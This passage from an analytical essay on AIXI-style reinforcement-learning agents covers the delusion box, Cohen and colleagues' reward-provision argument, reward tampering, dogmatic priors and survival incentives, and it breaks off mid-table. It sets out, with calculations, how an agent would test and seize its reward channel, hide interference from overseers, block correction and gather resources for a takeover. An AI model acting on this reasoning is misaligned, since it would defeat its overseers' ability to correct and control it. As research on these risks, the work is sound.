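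This bound is proved, but it may give little protection. With infinitely many hypotheses, the entropy of the prior can be infinite, but the information available in a particular true environment $\mu$ is still at most $\log_2(1/w(\mu))$. Under the universal prior, this is roughly the length in bits of the shortest program for that environment. For a world about as detailed as ours, that could be enormous, and the agent might never come close to the limit.

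In a noisy world the agent may also never finish learning. After the gate has opened twice, the agent still expects 0.03 bits from the lever, and its posterior will approach certainty without reaching it. When the unknown quantity is a probability that could take any value, as with the dispensers in the broad maze model, doubling the number of observations adds only about half a bit. An agent with no other goal will prefer even a thousandth of a bit to the zero it expects from shutdown. If the agent also has other goals, or if exploring carries a penalty, it will stop when the expected gain becomes too small.

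The entropy-seeking agent is an exception because noise does not run out, so it always has a reason to stay switched on and keep its coin. Its attraction to noise makes it a poor explorer but also gives it a more lasting interest in survival. However, it needs few resources. An agent that can distinguish only 16 observations can receive at most 4 bits of entropy per step, and one 16-sided die would supply them.

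## The case that a learning agent will take control of its reward

Orseau's claim that knowledge cannot be faked came from comparing knowledge with goals that an agent can fake. Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, argued that three of four idealised learners would falsify their own observations if given the means. On the view that developed from this work, a capable agent that learns from reward will take over whatever produces the reward and then seek security and resources to keep control, whatever task its designers intended.

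### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau divide the agent's world into an inner environment, which contains everything the designers care about, and a "delusion box" between that environment and the agent's sensors. The box stands for any mechanism that lets an agent alter its own inputs, such as access to the hardware that delivers reward. At each step the agent sends an action to the inner environment and a program $d_t$ to the box. The box applies the program to the inner environment's observation $o^e_t$, so the agent sees $d_t(o^e_t)$. At first the box passes everything through unchanged. The agent has to discover that the box exists, and Ring and Orseau assume that its exploration has made it confident enough of this for the argument to hold.

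All four agents plan as AIXI does. They differ in what they value and in how they weight the future.

| Agent | What it values | What it does with the box |
|---|---|---|
| Reward-seeking | The reward, between 0 and 1, in each observation | Sets the reward to 1 |
| Goal-seeking | Observations that count as reaching a goal, once, and the sooner the better | Produces those observations |
| Prediction-seeking | Each correct prediction of its next observation | Produces a sequence that is easy to predict |
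| Knowledge-seeking | Ruling out as many hypotheses as possible by a set time ahead | Does not keep using it |

The reward-seeker must believe in the box before it relies on it. Let $P$ be its probability that the box exists and $\bar r$ the average reward it expects per step from honest work. If it programs the box, it expects at least $P$ per step. If it doesn't, Ring and Orseau allow it at most $P\bar r+(1-P)$, which generously assumes perfect reward in every world without a box. The agent therefore uses the box no later than when

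$$P>\frac{1}{2-\bar r}.$$

An agent that gets no reward from doing its task as intended switches by the time $P$ passes one half, and one that gets 0.9 per step switches by about 0.91. A higher reward may delay the switch, but near-certainty about the box is enough to make any agent switch if it gets less than the maximum reward.

The goal-seeker needs much less confidence because its utility halves with every step of delay. If reaching the goal without the box takes ten steps and the shortest sequence of observations that counts as success takes three, it uses the box once $P$ exceeds $2^{3-10}$, or 1 in 128. The prediction-seeker tries to avoid surprises, and a box that outputs only zeros removes them all. Both agents replace what the inner environment would have shown them, whereas the reward-seeker changes only its reward and still sees everything else. Ring and Orseau compare the reward-seeker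 to a drug user who can still reason.

The knowledge-seeker gains little from the box because it can't learn from observations it has faked. Once it knows the box exists, its remaining hypotheses differ about the inner environment, and it can rule them out only by observing that environment. Ring and Orseau conclude that only this agent behaves as designed. They claim only that its optimal version will not use the box *consistently*, and they offer most of their results as arguments rather than theorems.

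### From tampering to survival

These agents are immortal, so they lose nothing by deluding themselves. Ring and Orseau then let the environment read and overwrite the agent's program. For comparison, they define a survival agent, which gets utility 1 at each step when its program is still the original and 0 otherwise.

Suppose the environment can change the reward-seeker only into a "simpleton", which always takes the same action and sets the box to output 0. While the reward-seeker's program is intact, it can use the box to give itself a reward of 1 at every step. After the change it gets 0. It gets full reward exactly when its program survives, so its utility is the same as the survival agent's. Ring and Orseau argue this for the optimal agent that already knows its environment, and they expect a learner to eventually behave the same way.

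The designers' task no longer affects what this agent does. It would protect its program and the box whether they had rewarded it for making paperclips or for curing cancer. This conclusion is stronger than that of the power-seeking theorems, but it also assumes more: that the agent values the number it receives, that it has the box, and that losing its program is the only threat.

An agent that tries to survive also need not be aggressive. Ring and Orseau list hiding, eliminating threats and negotiating as ways for the goal-seeker to reach a safe state in which to use the box. A survival agent may even become timid. If it believes that some action would delete its program for one step, it will never try that action again, so it won't find out whether the danger has passed. The knowledge-seeker does not turn into a survival agent, because survival alone gives it no utility.

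### A box that reports how good the world is

Ring and Orseau start from an agent that is already confident it can tamper. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, use a thought experiment that favours the designers to argue that an agent without that confidence would probably acquire it.

A magic box displays a number between 0 and 1 that accurately measures how good the world is. This assumes away the problem of defining "good". The designers point a camera at the box, and a program reads the digits and passes them to the agent as its reward. Nobody can write a complete model of the real world for the agent, so it has to learn how its actions affect the number.

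Two hypotheses fit the agent's entire record of rewards. In the distal model, reward equals the number on the box, and in the proximal model, it equals the number the camera sees. In the Hear This Idea interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, Cohen explains that "proximal" means close to the agent's own computation and "distal" means further away. In other hypotheses, reward equals a number elsewhere on the same chain, such as the one that travels down the wire. As long as nothing comes between the box and the camera, the distal and proximal models assign the same probability to every reward. Under Bayes' rule, their relative weights therefore stay the same as in the prior, however much data the agent collects.

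Cohen and Hutter's *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback*, published in The Conversation, describes an agent that distinguishes the two models by putting a piece of paper with a different number on it between the box and the camera. If the box shows 0.6 and the paper shows 1, the distal model predicts a reward of 0.6 and the proximal model predicts 1. The agent receives 1. From then on, it works to raise the number the camera records, regardless of how good the world is.

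This result was predictable from the wiring. The agent's reward is whatever reaches it through the camera, so the proximal model is the more accurate account of its environment. Cohen and colleagues make the same point about any observation that informs an agent about its goal. If people send a reward to show that they are satisfied, the agent may conclude that sending the reward is what satisfied them, and no observation can refute this.

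In this example, the agent does its task only until it learns the dynamics. Nothing similar happens in the power-seeking theorems, because they treat reward as a fixed function of the true state. An agent in those theorems gains nothing by covering a camera unless its goal happens to favour states where the camera is covered.

### The six assumptions

Cohen states and defends each assumption in a companion essay, *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*. The assumptions, paraphrased here, support the argument as follows.

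| Assumption | The step it supports |
|---|---|
| 1. A sufficiently advanced agent forms hypotheses about its unknown environment at least as well as people do. | People can think of the proximal model, so the agent will too. |
| 2. It probably understands what learning costs and what it brings, and acts rationally on that. | It runs a test that is worth running. |
| 3. Its prior probably does not favour the distal model by a large margin. | The proximal model has enough weight to be worth testing. |
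| 4. Under both models, a test that separates them probably costs little. | The test pays. |
| 5. If we can't conceive of a theoretical argument that rules something out, an agent with a wide enough range of actions can probably do it. | The agent has some way to gain lasting control of its reward. |
| 6. A sufficiently advanced agent can probably defeat a less capable opponent in any game that it is possible to win. | It succeeds even if people try to stop it. |

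The first four assumptions lead to the conclusion that the agent will tamper with its reward, and the last two are needed to conclude that the result will be catastrophic. One critic of the essay could follow the argument as far as the tampering but thought that anything beyond it needed further assumptions. Cohen himself noticed a missing assumption, which is that a test must be possible at all. He includes it in the fourth assumption by treating an impossible test as infinitely expensive.

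### When the test pays

Assumptions 2 to 4 together amount to a claim about the value of information, which we can check with a short calculation. The figures are illustrative and do not come from Cohen and colleagues.

Suppose honest work earns the agent $r$ per step, full control of the camera would earn it 1 per step, and $T$ steps remain. The agent gives the proximal model weight $p$ and the distal model weight $1-p$, and the test costs it $c$ in lost reward. Without the test it expects $rT$. With the test it expects $pT+(1-p)rT-c$, because it takes control if the proximal model is right and goes back to work if it isn't. The test therefore pays if

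$$p>\frac{c}{(1-r)\,T}.$$

With $r=0.6$ and $c=5$, the smallest weight that justifies a test falls quickly as the horizon grows:

| Steps remaining | Smallest weight on the proximal model |
|---|---|
| 10 | The test never pays |
| 100 | 0.125 |
| 10,000 | 0.00125 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0000125 |

An agent with a million steps ahead of it should test the proximal model even if it thinks that model has only a 1 in 50,000 chance of being right. In Hear This Idea, Cohen says an agent should not bother testing if it cares only about its next five rewards and finds one model a billion times more likely than the other. This is why designers who want to remove the incentive often consider short-sighted agents.

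The formula leaves out the people who are watching. Suppose they notice the test and switch the agent off for good with probability $s$. The agent now risks a share of all its future reward, so the cost grows with the horizon. If we ignore the small fixed cost $c$, the test pays only if

$$p>\frac{s\,r}{(1-s)(1-r)}.$$

The condition no longer depends on $T$, the number of steps left. With $r=0.6$ and a 1 per cent chance of shutdown, the test is worthwhile only if the agent gives the proximal model a probability of at least 1.5 per cent. With a 10 per cent chance of shutdown, the threshold rises to about 17 per cent, and with a 40 per cent chance the test is never worthwhile. Whether the fourth assumption holds therefore depends partly on oversight.

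Cohen argues in the essay that anyone who says a test would require a large sacrifice from the agent is claiming that no test requires a smaller one, which is a strong claim to make about a very resourceful agent. He doubts that people could block every test that requires little sacrifice. This is plausible for an agent much cleverer than its overseers, since it needs only to interfere for a moment without anyone noticing. It is less plausible for an agent of moderate ability, which may also misjudge the chance of detection.

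The test is also useless if its result would not change what the agent does. Suppose the agent expects an attempt to seize its reward to succeed with probability $q$, and expects permanent shutdown if the attempt fails. It should make the attempt only if $q$ is greater than $r$, its reward per step. An agent that earns 0.6 per step and has an even chance of success would leave its reward alone even if it knew the proximal model was true, so it has no reason to run the test. The fourth step therefore also depends on the fifth and sixth assumptions.

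But the agent might learn the truth without running a test. Dirt on the lens could make the program read a 3 as an 8. If the agent could also see the box some other way, it would notice that its reward followed the program's reading rather than the number on the box, which would refute the distal model. Good oversight may deter deliberate tests, but it can't keep the agent ignorant forever if the equipment sometimes fails.

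### Securing the reward

An agent that has learned to get a reward of 1 by holding up a paper with a 1 on it would do more than hold it up and wait, because people would take the paper away. If it got 1 per step for ten steps before they switched it off, it would collect 10, whereas 10,000 steps of its intended task at 0.6 per step would earn 6,000. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues recall an experiment in which rats that could stimulate their brains' pleasure centres by pressing a button forgot to eat and sleep. A far-sighted planner would not neglect what it needed to keep receiving reward.

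Cohen therefore expects an advanced agent to avoid interfering in any way people would recognise until they can no longer stop it. If he is right, good behaviour during a trial is weak evidence of what the agent will do later. CHAI's *Regulating Advanced Artificial Agents* (2024), which introduces a later policy paper led by Cohen, calls for rules that address "the prospect of AI systems that cannot be safely tested".

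University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans* illustrates the next step with an agent that gets reward when its camera detects a smile. The agent glues a photograph of a smiling person over the lens, and then it might eliminate any real person who could remove the photograph. Asteroids and cosmic rays could also damage the camera, and the agent could always use more energy to make such damage a little less likely. Cohen and Hutter conclude that the agent would compete with us for all the usable energy on Earth, and if it won, we would have none left to grow food.

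Even a small risk of a comet could justify such effort. In the interview, Cohen imagines an agent that can raise its chance of maximal reward over the next million years from $1-10^{-6}$ to $1-10^{-7}$. The gain is less than a millionth of the total, but the agent takes it because using the energy sacrifices nothing it values. Discounting the future more heavily would shrink the gain but not eliminate it. A penalty for using energy could stop the agent if the penalty were part of what it maximised and it could not tamper with the penalty too.

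The conclusion that the agent would use *all* available energy is harder to defend. A comet shield needs mines, factories and perhaps other intelligent machines, and each could go wrong in a way that threatens the camera. Cohen uses similar reasoning when the interviewer asks why the agent would not rewrite its own code. He says that once things are going extremely well, doing something that has never been done before becomes less attractive. The same reasoning should limit how much the agent builds to protect the camera. It would stop when the next measure would add as much risk as it removed. The argument doesn't show where that point is, and it could be far beyond what people could survive.

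Cohen thinks other advanced agents could not guard against the first one if they also learn from reward. The most capable agent could offer to secure maximal reward for all of them, and the others would have no reason to refuse. This assumes that they believe the offer and have also come to value their own reward signals.

Cohen accepts that an agent convinced of the distal model might also seek power, to keep the number on the box high. The result would be good for the world, because the magic box is truthful by definition. If a person typed in the rewards instead, an agent that wanted that person to be truly satisfied might refrain from a takeover the person would hate.

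Under the proximal model, the agent tries to make one state of affairs last forever and would give up other futures to make that state more secure, so it is not an option-seeker in the usual sense.

### Do trained agents aim at reward?

Everything so far concerns agents that choose their actions to maximise predicted reward, as AIXI does by definition. Alex Turner, lead author of the power-seeking theorems, argues in the post *Reward is not the optimization target* that trained agents need not work this way. During training, reward strengthens whatever computation led to it, which can leave the agent with a goal other than reward, or with habits that never refer to reward.

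The interviewer in Hear This Idea explains the difference with dogs. A trainer who rewards a trick with treats may get a dog that wants treats and raids the cupboard for more. A breeder who keeps the best performer from each litter may get dogs that do the trick equally well without learning that anyone was selecting them.

Cohen replies with the example of an agent that plays a series of unfamiliar video games, fifty times each. To do well, it has to use its first few attempts at each game to learn what produces a good score, and the rest to get one. It must therefore treat some of its observations as evidence about what it should do, and Cohen's argument relies on "reward" only in this sense. The evidence arrives through a physical channel that the agent can interfere with. He adds that an agent is unlikely to become far better than people at collecting reward across many kinds of task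 without trying to collect it.

Cohen grants that an agent with one narrow task can be an exception, and he thinks much of the disagreement is about wording. His opponents say that a chess program just wants to win, while he says that the program is certain that reward comes from winning. Both descriptions predict the same moves, but he prefers his own because it highlights the strong bias such an agent must have, which makes the objection a doubt about the third assumption.

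One critic of the essay described a monk who realises that narcotics would feel better than any meditation, and that taking them would change what he wants. The monk still refuses them, because he judges them by the goals he has now. Another critic pointed out that a player who loves high scores may not want a score obtained by cheating. Such a player acts like someone who maximises the score he *would have had* without cheating.

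Cohen answered that an agent's deeper motives don't matter, because we can analyse an agent that pursues reward without knowing why it does so. Similarly, we don't need to know why Edward Snowden wants to enter the White House to predict what would happen if he tried. But motives do matter here, because the honest player and the cheat behave alike in every ordinary game and behave differently when one of them finds a way to forge the score.

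The critics have the better argument here. The video-game example shows that a capable agent must use its score as evidence, but not that it would still want a high score after cutting the connection between the score and what it was evidence of. A doctor relies on a thermometer, but she doesn't hold it over a lamp to make a cold patient warm, because she would learn nothing about the patient from a reading she had forged. An agent would still want the high score only if it valued the signal itself. AIXI does by definition, and a trained agent may or may not.

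But the critics have not shown that training would produce an agent like the doctor. If the agent has no opportunity to tamper during training, both kinds of agent get the same reward, so training can't select between them. If it has an opportunity and tampering increases the reward, training strengthens the tendency to tamper.

Human beings are the usual counterexample, since evolution selected us for having many descendants, yet few of us try to have as many as possible. Cohen replies that evolution is slow and acts only on events that really happen, so it has not yet adapted us to a world with sperm banks. A reinforcement learning algorithm with a model of the world could train an agent on situations that have never occurred. This would push the agent towards valuing the reward signal if the imagined situations included tampering with that signal and the algorithm scored them by the signal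 received. Designers control both conditions, at least in principle.

The two sides also disagree about why people don't devote their lives to stimulating their dopamine systems. Cohen says that many human drives are innate, so human behavior is weak evidence about agents that learn only from reward. He accuses his opponents of assuming that the brain only does reinforcement learning. A critic replied that the opponents' account of the brain also included genetically fixed reward circuits and learning by prediction. The exchange has not settled what an artificial learner would do.

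An agent indifferent to reward might still want to control the reward channel. Turner's post quotes Quintin Pope's suggestion that an AI would want to control its reward button to stop anyone from using it to change the AI's values. This would be a case of protecting one's final goals, which Omohundro and Bostrom had already included in their lists of instrumental goals. But an agent that values reward wants the button held down indefinitely and has to keep defending it, while Pope's agent could disconnect the button and go back to pursuing its own goals.

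### How much the prior favours the distal model

For AIXI we can state the third assumption exactly, because each extra bit in a program halves the program's weight. Suppose the shortest program for the proximal model is $k$ bits longer than the shortest for the distal model, and no other hypothesis matters. The proximal model then has weight $1/(1+2^k)$. With $r=0.6$ and $c=5$ as earlier, and no risk of shutdown, the test is worth running if the agent has more than $12.5\,(1+2^k)$ steps left. A gap of 10 bits requires about 12,800 steps. A gap of 30 bits requires 13 billion, which at one step per second is more than 400 years.

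The gap depends on what the agent already has to model. Cohen thinks his assumption fails for an agent that has only seen chessboards. For such an agent, "reward comes from winning" is a short hypothesis, while the alternative has to describe a planet, a computer on it that simulates chess, and the memory cell that records who won. An agent that does useful work in the physical world must understand cameras and computers anyway, and developers may well start with a pre-trained model that already does. For that agent, the hypothesis "reward is what the camera sees" is hardly longer than "reward is what the box shows".

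The proximal model could even be shorter than the distal one. Under either model, the agent has to predict its own camera images. The proximal model can take the reward directly from the predicted image, whereas the distal model needs a separate description of the box. The third assumption therefore looks reasonable for an idealised agent with broad experience.

Designers might try to widen the gap. One of the interviewers suggests showing the agent false numbers during training and marking them as mistakes. Cohen points out that the mark is also a physical signal, for instance from a button. The proximal model needs only a small amendment to fit this data, becoming "what the camera sees when nobody is pressing the button". He leaves open whether many such measures could together create a large enough bias, and would like researchers to find out.

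Cohen also argues that an agent which dismisses reasonable hypotheses without evidence is dogmatic, and that dogmatism makes an agent less competent in general. But a bias could be confined to hypotheses about the agent's own reward and do little damage elsewhere, just as the monk's refusal to try narcotics doesn't impair his judgement about other matters.

Program length is a poor guide to a neural network's biases, which depend on its architecture and training data. In the essay, Cohen considers very advanced agents built by people who don't try to avoid his assumptions. He estimates a 25 per cent chance that the third assumption fails for at least 35 per cent of these agents, and a 3 per cent chance that it fails for at least 90 per cent. He deliberately skews these figures towards optimism, and they are personal judgements that aren't based on measurements.

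### Agents that can no longer test

Designers could also make the test impossible. Cohen considers an agent that stops receiving reward at some point, knows this, and from then on maximises the reward it *would* have received. The proximal and distal models now agree about everything the agent will ever observe, so it has nothing to test. With weight $p$ on the proximal model it maximises

$$p\times(\text{number the camera sees})+(1-p)\times(\text{number on the box}).$$

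Both numbers lie between 0 and 1, so neither can dominate unless the other's weight is very small. An agent with ample resources would put a 1 in front of the camera, protect it, and also make the world as good as it could.

If resources are limited, the weights matter more. Suppose that success at each project grows with the square root of the share of resources it gets. The agent then gives the camera a share of $p^2/(p^2+(1-p)^2)$, which is half of its resources at $p=0.5$ but only 1.2 per cent at $p=0.1$. A moderate bias towards the distal model would therefore reduce the camera's share considerably, even if it were too weak to deter a far-sighted agent from testing.

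Cohen thinks this approach and some related ones might be safe. In one of these, designed by Tom Everitt, the agent learns only from the rewards it would have seen had it followed a fixed policy known to be safe. The agent then loses some or all of its ability to improve its understanding of what people want. Cohen expects few developers to accept this loss unless they have a specific reason to.

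### Scoring plans by the current reward function

In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019) look for designs that remove the incentive to tamper with reward, even from very capable agents. They distinguish between changing the program that computes the reward and falsifying the information that goes into it. Changing the program has a real precedent in some versions of Super Mario, where a bug lets a player run arbitrary code from inside the game by making a particular sequence of moves.

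In their running example, an agent pushes objects around a grid that contains one diamond and three rocks. Its reward at each step is the number of diamonds in a goal area minus the number of rocks there. Suppose the agent can also edit the reward program so that each rock adds one to the reward instead of subtracting one. An ordinary reward-maximiser would get 1 per step by delivering only the diamond, but 4 per step by editing the program and delivering all four objects, so it edits the program.

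Everitt, Kumar and Hutter, in *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering*, propose current-RF optimisation, where RF stands for reward function. The agent predicts what would happen under each plan, including any change to its reward program, but scores every outcome with its current program, just as the monk judged the drug by his present goals. Under the current program, a goal area with one diamond and three rocks is worth $1-3=-2$ per step, so the agent leaves the program alone and delivers the diamond.

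A designer still has to decide what the agent should assume about its own later behaviour. Suppose the users realise they wanted rocks all along and plan to correct the program. If the agent foresees that it will then collect rocks, it expects a score of $-3$ by its current standard, so it has a reason to block the correction, which Everitt and colleagues also count as tampering. If the agent instead plans as though it will always follow its current program, the correction doesn't change the score it expects, so it has no reason to interfere. But that assumption is false, and the agent may begin long projects that it will later abandon.

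Everitt and colleagues check for these incentives with causal influence diagrams, which show decisions, events and rewards as points joined by arrows. An agent can have a reason to influence an event only if a path of arrows leads from one of its decisions through the event to something it maximises. Such a path doesn't prove that the incentive exists, since the influence along it may be zero. The diagram represents unknown dynamics as a hidden quantity that affects how states change. The agent can't alter this quantity, so adding it creates no new path from the agent's decisions through the reward program. The protection therefore holds for an agent that is still learning its environment, unlike many of the results about options.

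Current-RF optimisation does not protect the inputs to the reward function. If the function judges the goal area from a camera image, a photograph of a diamond scores as highly as a real one. Cohen expects such an agent to take control of these inputs, much as his own agent takes control of its reward. He also thinks that tampering with the reward function itself is hardly a problem for agents that plan with a model, because an agent that knows its reward function has no need to represent it as something its actions could change.

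Everitt and colleagues treat false inputs as a separate problem with its own design principles. Cohen objects that their solution works only in a known environment, and that nobody can write down an accurate model of the real world for the agent to use. Bill Hibbard had earlier proposed defining utility on the agent's model of the world instead of on its observations. An agent that put up the photograph itself would know there was no diamond behind it, and would gain nothing. But if the agent has learned its model from experience, somebody must still identify which part of the model stands for diamonds and which stands for pictures of them, and everything the agent saw in training may fit both.

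## The case that uncertainty leaves behaviour unpredictable

The fourth view of uncertainty starts from cases where two models fit everything an agent has seen, as the proximal and distal models of reward do, so the agent's prior determines which one it acts on. If the prior can determine whether an agent tests its camera, it may also determine whether the agent explores, protects itself or keeps any options open. Someone who knew only that the agent was rational and had a goal could then predict very little about its behaviour.

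Support for this view comes partly from mathematical work on AIXI and partly from philosophers who doubt that instrumental convergence predicts much, even for agents that know their environment.

### A prior that punishes disobedience

The choice of universal machine behind AIXI's prior hardly matters for pure prediction, because switching machines changes the number of mistakes on a computable sequence by at most a constant. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) proves that no similar guarantee holds for an agent that acts.

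Take any policy $\pi$ that a program could carry out, for example "stay in this room and never open the door". Let $\xi$ be an ordinary universal mixture. Now define an environment $\nu$ that behaves exactly as $\xi$ predicts while the agent follows $\pi$, and pays a reward of 0 for ever once the agent departs from it. Leike and Hutter call this outcome hell, and the prior that threatens it dogmatic. The new mixture is

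$$\xi'=\tfrac{1}{2}\,\nu+\tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\xi,$$

where $\varepsilon$ is a small positive number. It still gives some weight to every computable environment, so it counts as universal, but nearly all the weight is on $\nu$.

While the agent obeys, $\nu$ and $\xi$ predict the same observations, so their relative weights stay at 1 to $\varepsilon$. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the agent's value is a weighted average of them. Disobeying is then worth at most $\varepsilon/(1+\varepsilon)$, since the agent expects nothing in $\nu$ and at best 1 in $\xi$. Obeying is worth at least what $\pi$ is worth under $\xi$. So after any history $h$ in which it has obeyed so far, AIXI goes on obeying if

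$$V_{\xi}^{\pi}(h)>\varepsilon.$$

With $\varepsilon=0.01$, AIXI gives the punishing world 99 per cent of the weight and values opening the door at less than 0.01. It will stay in a room where the reward is 0.02 a step, even if the reward in the next room would be 1. It will open the door only if it values staying even less.

This condition doesn't rule out policies that are plainly bad for AIXI, such as switching itself off, because $\varepsilon$ can be as small as we like. A universal mixture always includes some worlds in which pressing the off switch brings reward, so even that policy has a value above zero, and we can choose an $\varepsilon$ below it. Leike and Hutter show that, for an agent with a finite lifetime, every policy is AIXI's behaviour under some universal prior. They also show that under some universal priors "do nothing" earns almost as much expected reward as AIXI does.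 Achieving the highest expected reward across all computable worlds is therefore compatible with almost any behaviour.

It follows that not all universal agents seek options. Some do, since $\pi$ could be a policy of seizing every resource within reach. The obedient agent even confirms the thesis of instrumental convergence in one respect, because it stays in its room to avoid what it takes to be a trap. But an observer who doesn't know the agent's prior can't predict where it will go.

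*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* extends the problem beyond AIXI, with a similar proof for any Bayesian mixture over the same class of environments. The proof pairs each environment with a punishing twin that has far more weight. The problem doesn't affect agents that care only about their next reward, because threats about the distant future can't move them. It also doesn't affect agents that look ever further ahead, if all their hypotheses are MDPs in which they can get back to any state from any other. Hell is impossible in such environments, so a dogmatic prior can control the behaviour only of agents that think some mistakes may be permanent.

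Defenders of a general prediction can answer that this prior is rigged. A program for $\nu$ must contain a description of $\pi$ and a rule for punishing departures from it, so on most machines it would start with a low weight. Another program of nearly the same length rewards the same departures with 1 for ever, and the two should roughly cancel. If a prior has no special connection with $\pi$, the punishment should have little effect on AIXI's behaviour.

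I find this answer convincing for priors that nobody has rigged, but it is hard to turn into a theorem. Leike and Hutter would like to exclude rigged machines as unnatural, but they report that the one serious attempt to identify natural machines, by Markus Müller, failed. Requiring that each machine can imitate the other with a short program doesn't exclude the rigged ones. With $\varepsilon=0.01$, the rigged machine needs only seven extra bits to run any program written for the original, and the translation in the other direction is also short if $\pi$ is simple. The result refutes the claim that all universal agents seek options, but whether most do depends on how one counts priors, and there is no agreed way to count them.

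Designers can also weaken the prior's influence by making the agent explore more than it thinks worthwhile. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* gives the example of Thompson sampling, in which an agent draws one hypothesis at random according to its current weights and acts for a while as if it were true. The agent in the room would draw a hypothesis other than $\nu$ about once in a hundred draws and open the door. This would refute $\nu$ for good if nothing bad happened, but the agent would suffer the punishment if it was real.

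### Missing probability as death or as ignorance

Predictions about survival run into the shortfall that misled the entropy-seeking agent: AIXI's probabilities for its next observation add up to less than 1. Designers can't remove it by leaving out the programs that stop producing output, because no algorithm can identify them all. Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, interpret the shortfall as the agent's estimate of its chance of dying. For an environment $\nu$, a history $h$ and an action $a$, the chance of death is

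$$L_\nu(ha)=1-\sum_e \nu(e\mid ha),$$

the probability that no observation $e$ arrives. Without an observation the agent can't act again, because its policy only assigns actions to histories that end in one.

Martin and colleagues prove that such an agent behaves exactly as if death were a state with no exit and a reward of 0 at every step. The 0 is a side effect of the formula for value, which adds up rewards only over histories that continue.

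Adding the same number to every reward normally doesn't change an agent's choices, but here it can, because death keeps a value of 0 while the other values shift. Martin and colleagues prove that if rewards are never negative, an agent that knows its environment avoids any action that would certainly kill it, provided some other action has a value above zero. They also prove that if all rewards are negative, such an agent takes a fatal action as soon as it has one. Shifting the usual reward range of 0 to 1 down to −1 to 0 therefore changes death from the worst outcome to the best.

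Wyeth and Hutter (2025) give an example in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*. A safe action always gives a reward of 1. A dangerous action gives a reward of 2, but each time it has an even chance of ending the interaction before the reward arrives. The first reward counts for a half, the next for a quarter, and so on. Always taking the safe action is worth 1 and always taking the dangerous one is worth 2/3, so the agent plays safe. If we subtract 3 from every reward, the safe action gives −2 and the dangerous one −1. The totals become −2 and −1/3, so the agent takes the dangerous action at every step. It would do so even if the dangerous action gave −3, because ending the interaction early would spare it the later losses.

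Martin and colleagues tentatively suggest giving an agent negative rewards as a tripwire. The agent would destroy itself once it was capable enough to find a way, before it could become a threat. They admit that an agent trying to destroy itself would be dangerous too.

An agent that doesn't know its environment also has to estimate how dangerous that environment is, and its evidence is one-sided because it never observes its own death. Suppose it starts by giving equal weight to the hypothesis that every step is safe and the hypothesis that every step carries a 10 per cent chance of death. After surviving ten steps, it gives the dangerous hypothesis a weight of 26 per cent, and after fifty steps about half of one per cent. Martin and colleagues prove a general version of this result for AIXI, whose estimate of the chance of dying on its actual path goes to zero as it survives, whatever the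 true chance is.

The agent is right to infer that it is probably in the safe world. Only about one agent in two hundred would survive fifty steps of the dangerous world, so nearly all agents that last that long are in the safe one. But the rare agent that survives the dangerous world will also have lost its reasons for taking precautions, so a long record of survival is no sign that an agent will protect itself. An agent that avoids a danger, by contrast, learns nothing about it. If AIXI stands beside a cliff and never jumps, its belief that the fall would kill it never changes.

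Wyeth and Hutter question whether the missing probability has anything to do with death. They know of no strong argument that programs tend to stop when an agent would die. A program's stopping can also mean that the hypothesis fails to predict what comes next. On this reading, the missing probability represents ignorance, and the agent has a credal set, a family of probability distributions with one for every way of spreading the missing probability over possible futures. Wyeth and Hutter value plans with the Choquet integral, which extends the ordinary average to probabilities that don't add up to 1. For beliefs of this kind, it amounts to giving the missing probability to the worst possible future.

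If the lowest possible reward is 0, the worst future is a reward of 0 forever, and the ignorance reading gives the same values as the death reading. But under the ignorance reading, shifting the rewards also shifts the value of the worst future, so the agent's choice stays the same. Rescaling, the remedy for the entropy-seeking agent, leaves out the danger. The table applies all three methods to Wyeth and Hutter's example, assuming that the lowest possible reward is 0 before the shift. The values of 1 and 0.67 are theirs, and the other figures are new calculations.

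| How the agent treats the missing probability | Rewards of 1 and 2 | Rewards of −2 and −1 |
|---|---|---|
| As death | Safe 1, dangerous 0.67 | Safe −2, dangerous −0.33 |
| As ignorance | Safe 1, dangerous 0.67 | Safe −2, dangerous −2.33 |
| Rescaled to add up to 1 | Safe 1, dangerous 2 | Safe −2, dangerous −1 |

An agent may therefore avoid, seek or disregard the same danger because of a convention that has nothing to do with its task.

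This weakens predictions about survival less than it might seem to. If designers keep rewards between 0 and 1, the agent avoids certain death whether missing probability is read as death or as ignorance. Physical dangers also don't have to appear as missing probability. AIXI can instead expect a falling anvil, like the one in Orseau's example, to be followed by a reward of 0 forever, and step out of the way. In their paper on bad priors, Leike and Hutter call the missing probability primarily a technical trick and say that nothing depends on how one interprets it.

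An agent protects itself only if it expects its future to be better than what would follow its destruction. It can't learn from its own experience what would follow, so its estimate has to come from its prior or from generalising about other things it has seen destroyed.

### Less chance or more choice

The philosophers' doubts apply even to an agent that knows exactly how its world works. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia whose desires are unknown. Gallow represents her desires by assigning a number to each way the world might turn out, and assumes that she picks the act with the highest expected value. If two acts have different expected consequences, infinitely many possible desires favour one and infinitely many favour the other, so we can't be certain which act she will choose. But if we draw her desires at random, she may still be more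 likely to choose some acts than others.

Gallow finds that the agent leans towards acts that leave less to chance, preserve its present desires or give it more choices later. Gallow finds no such bias towards the other items on Bostrom's list, which include survival, resources and better technology. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) dispute even the bias towards preserving desires, arguing in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to keep its goals.

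A bias against chance could arise, for example, if every outcome is worth an independent random amount to Sia, uniform between 0 and 1. A coin flip between two outcomes is worth their average, which is less likely to be very high than the value of a single outcome. The best of several acts usually has a very high value, so acts with a guaranteed outcome are disproportionately likely to be the best.

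Suppose the coin sends Sia to one of two rooms, and in either room she can choose between two outcomes. Gambling on the coin leaves more to chance than choosing a certain outcome does, but it also gives her a choice later, so the two biases conflict. The table shows how often she would gamble when the alternatives are a number of certain outcomes. The figures are a new calculation and do not come from Gallow.

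| Certain outcomes on offer | Equal share for each act | Takes a gamble with no later choice | Takes a gamble with a choice in each room |
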